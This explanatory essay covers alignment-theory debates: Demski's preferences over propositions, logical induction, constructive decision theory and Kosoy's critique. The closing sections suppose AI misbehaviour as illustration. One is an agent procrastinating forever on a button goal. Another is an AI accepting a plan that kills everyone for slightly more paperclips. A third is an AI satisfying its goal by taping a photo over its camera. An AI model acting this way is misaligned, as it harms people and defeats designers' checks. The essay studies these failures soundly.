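This version replaces the utility function with a "logically uncertain variable", a quantity defined by a formula whose value the agent may not know. Garrabrant and colleagues estimate such quantities from the prices of sentences. For example, suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and the prices of "utility is above 0", "above 1/4", "above 1/2" and "above 3/4" are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The estimate at this level of precision is their average, 0.6. If the agent then proves that utility is at most 3/4, the last price falls to 0, and if the other prices stay the same, the estimate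 falls to 0.525.

Dai also put preferences on sentences, but in his proposal each conjunction has a fixed score. In Demski's version, the value the agent gives to an event can change through reasoning alone. Demski finds this closer to human psychology. He struggles to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but finds it much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

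The revised version is still vulnerable to procrastination. If waiting has some benefit, the agent may wait forever while still believing that it will press the button one day. Logical induction permits this because it doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle, such as whether a process ever stops. Demski considers this an alignment problem because people watching the agent might strongly object. He leaves open how their feedback could correct it.

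### Deriving the states from preferences over programs

Academic decision theory has its own way to avoid starting from complete states. In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2021, first presented in 2004), Blume, Easley and Halpern argue that many decision problems don't come with a natural list of states and outcomes. They take preferences over short programs as basic and derive everything else from them. These programs represent the agent's options, unlike Dai's world programs, which represent universes.

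The programs consist of tests, such as "the economy will be strong next year", and basic choices, such as "buy shares" and "buy bonds". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice. The agent ranks these pieces of text.

The main axiom is called cancellation. The programs "if strong then shares else bonds" and "if strong then bonds else shares" together lead to one purchase of shares and one of bonds, whether or not the economy is strong. So do the programs "bonds" and "shares". The agent therefore must not prefer the first program to "bonds" and also the second to "shares". The first preference means that shares are better than bonds in a strong economy, and the second means that bonds are better than shares in a strong economy. The full axiom extends this rule to lists of programs of any length.

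Blume and colleagues prove that a ranking of programs satisfies cancellation exactly when some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities reproduces it. If the agent can compare every pair of programs, each state can be a list of which tests are true and which are false, so n tests produce at most 2ⁿ states. An agent that cannot compare some programs has several combinations of probabilities and utilities, and it prefers one program to another only if the first ranks higher under all of them.

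Even a complete ranking may fit many such combinations. Suppose the agent ranks "if strong then shares else bonds" first, then "bonds", "shares" and "if strong then bonds else shares". Both rows of this table reproduce the ranking.

| Probability of a strong economy | Shares, strong | Bonds, strong | Shares, weak | Bonds, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 24 | 12 | −4 | 4 |

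The four programs have expected utilities of 9, 6, 3 and 0 in both cases, so the ranking doesn't reveal how likely the agent thinks a strong economy is.

Because the tests are text, two descriptions of the same fact count as two tests. Blume and colleagues apply this to a 1982 experiment on lung cancer treatment, in which 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when they saw survival figures, but 44% did when they saw the equivalent death figures. Someone whose preference changes with the description can still satisfy cancellation if they haven't recognised that "90 out of 100 live" and "10 out of 100 die" are equivalent. An AI with preferences over sentences could likewise value two descriptions of the same outcome differently until it proves that they are equivalent, because cancellation requires its choices to be consistent only given the equivalences it already accepts.

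### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy agreed with Demski that the choice of vocabulary is a problem, but she rejected most of his argument, first in the comments on his post and later in a review of it.

She argued that a utility function doesn't have to depend on microscopic physics. Designers can define it in a "macroscopic" vocabulary that includes, say, people. The agent then learns a more detailed model of how things in this vocabulary behave, and that model can contain quarks without changing the utility function. This answers Demski's first objection well, since it keeps complete worlds and drops only the requirement to describe them in terms of basic physics.

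Demski doubted that one vocabulary would be enough to describe human values. He imagined someone who thinks partly like a classical economist, for whom only the satisfaction of individuals counts, and partly like a hippie, for whom people and things have good or bad energy. He thought somebody would have to work out how these outlooks fit together, which may never end and which averaging two utility functions would not achieve. Kosoy replied that no mathematical theory of rationality should be expected to solve this problem. People's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, so she would have an AI learn how they change.

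Kosoy also objected to discontinuous utilities like the button goal because they may leave the agent without a best policy. For example, this happens when pressing the button is worth slightly more each day. Demski suggested that such an agent could aim to limit its losses instead of eliminating them. He hoped that allowing a wide range of preferences would eventually help researchers prove guarantees about learning, but admitted that he had done nothing to test this.

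Her review challenges the calculation that made the button goal look easy. Suppose someone chooses a program by coin flips at the beginning of time, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, and no algorithm can compute it to arbitrary accuracy. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, much as knowing how many programs on a list halt lets us work out which ones do.

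The example shows what Demski loses by giving up the third claim. If a utility function over infinite histories is computable, its expected value is computable for every computable distribution. For the button goal, whether the expected value is computable depends on the distribution. A logical inductor would still produce an estimate each day, but Kosoy is not convinced that logical induction solves the problem, and Demski has not proved that it does.

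Another commenter proposed a utility function with only two inputs, "pressed" and "never pressed". A program can easily compute it, but the difficulty returns when the agent has to estimate the probability of each input. Demski answered that an agent naturally builds its picture of the world from what it observes, and it can observe only whether it has pressed the button so far.

Kosoy concludes that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers at most a hint of a solution to the vocabulary problem. A full solution would specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their utilities, and would include a proof of something useful about the resulting agent. She adds that her infra-Bayesian physicalism handles changes of physical theory without giving up utility functions, though it requires accepting the monotonicity principle. Demski conceded to another critic that he had described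 a possibly more useful alternative and had not made much of a case against utility functions as such.

### What the designers still have to write

Demski's approach lets an AI's designers state preferences about paperclips or people directly, without a finished theory of physics or a score for every possible history. The averaging condition makes the numbers they assign consistent, but it does not fill in the ones they leave out.

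Suppose the designers give "the factory makes paperclips" a utility of 10 and specify nothing else. The AI assigns a 99% probability to people surviving if the factory makes paperclips. It could value paperclips at 10 whether or not people survive. It could also value them at 20 if people survive and −980 if they don't, since 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 980 = 10. Both sets of values fit what the designers wrote, but an AI with the first set would accept a plan that kills everyone to make paperclips slightly more likely.

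The designers also have to connect the word "paperclip" to the world. With a utility function over physical states, they would write a detector that finds paperclips among the particles. If they assign utilities to events instead, the AI's beliefs make this connection by determining how strongly each observation or arrangement of particles supports "there is a paperclip on the tray". If those beliefs treat any picture of a paperclip as proof of a paperclip, the AI can satisfy its goal by taping a photograph over the camera.
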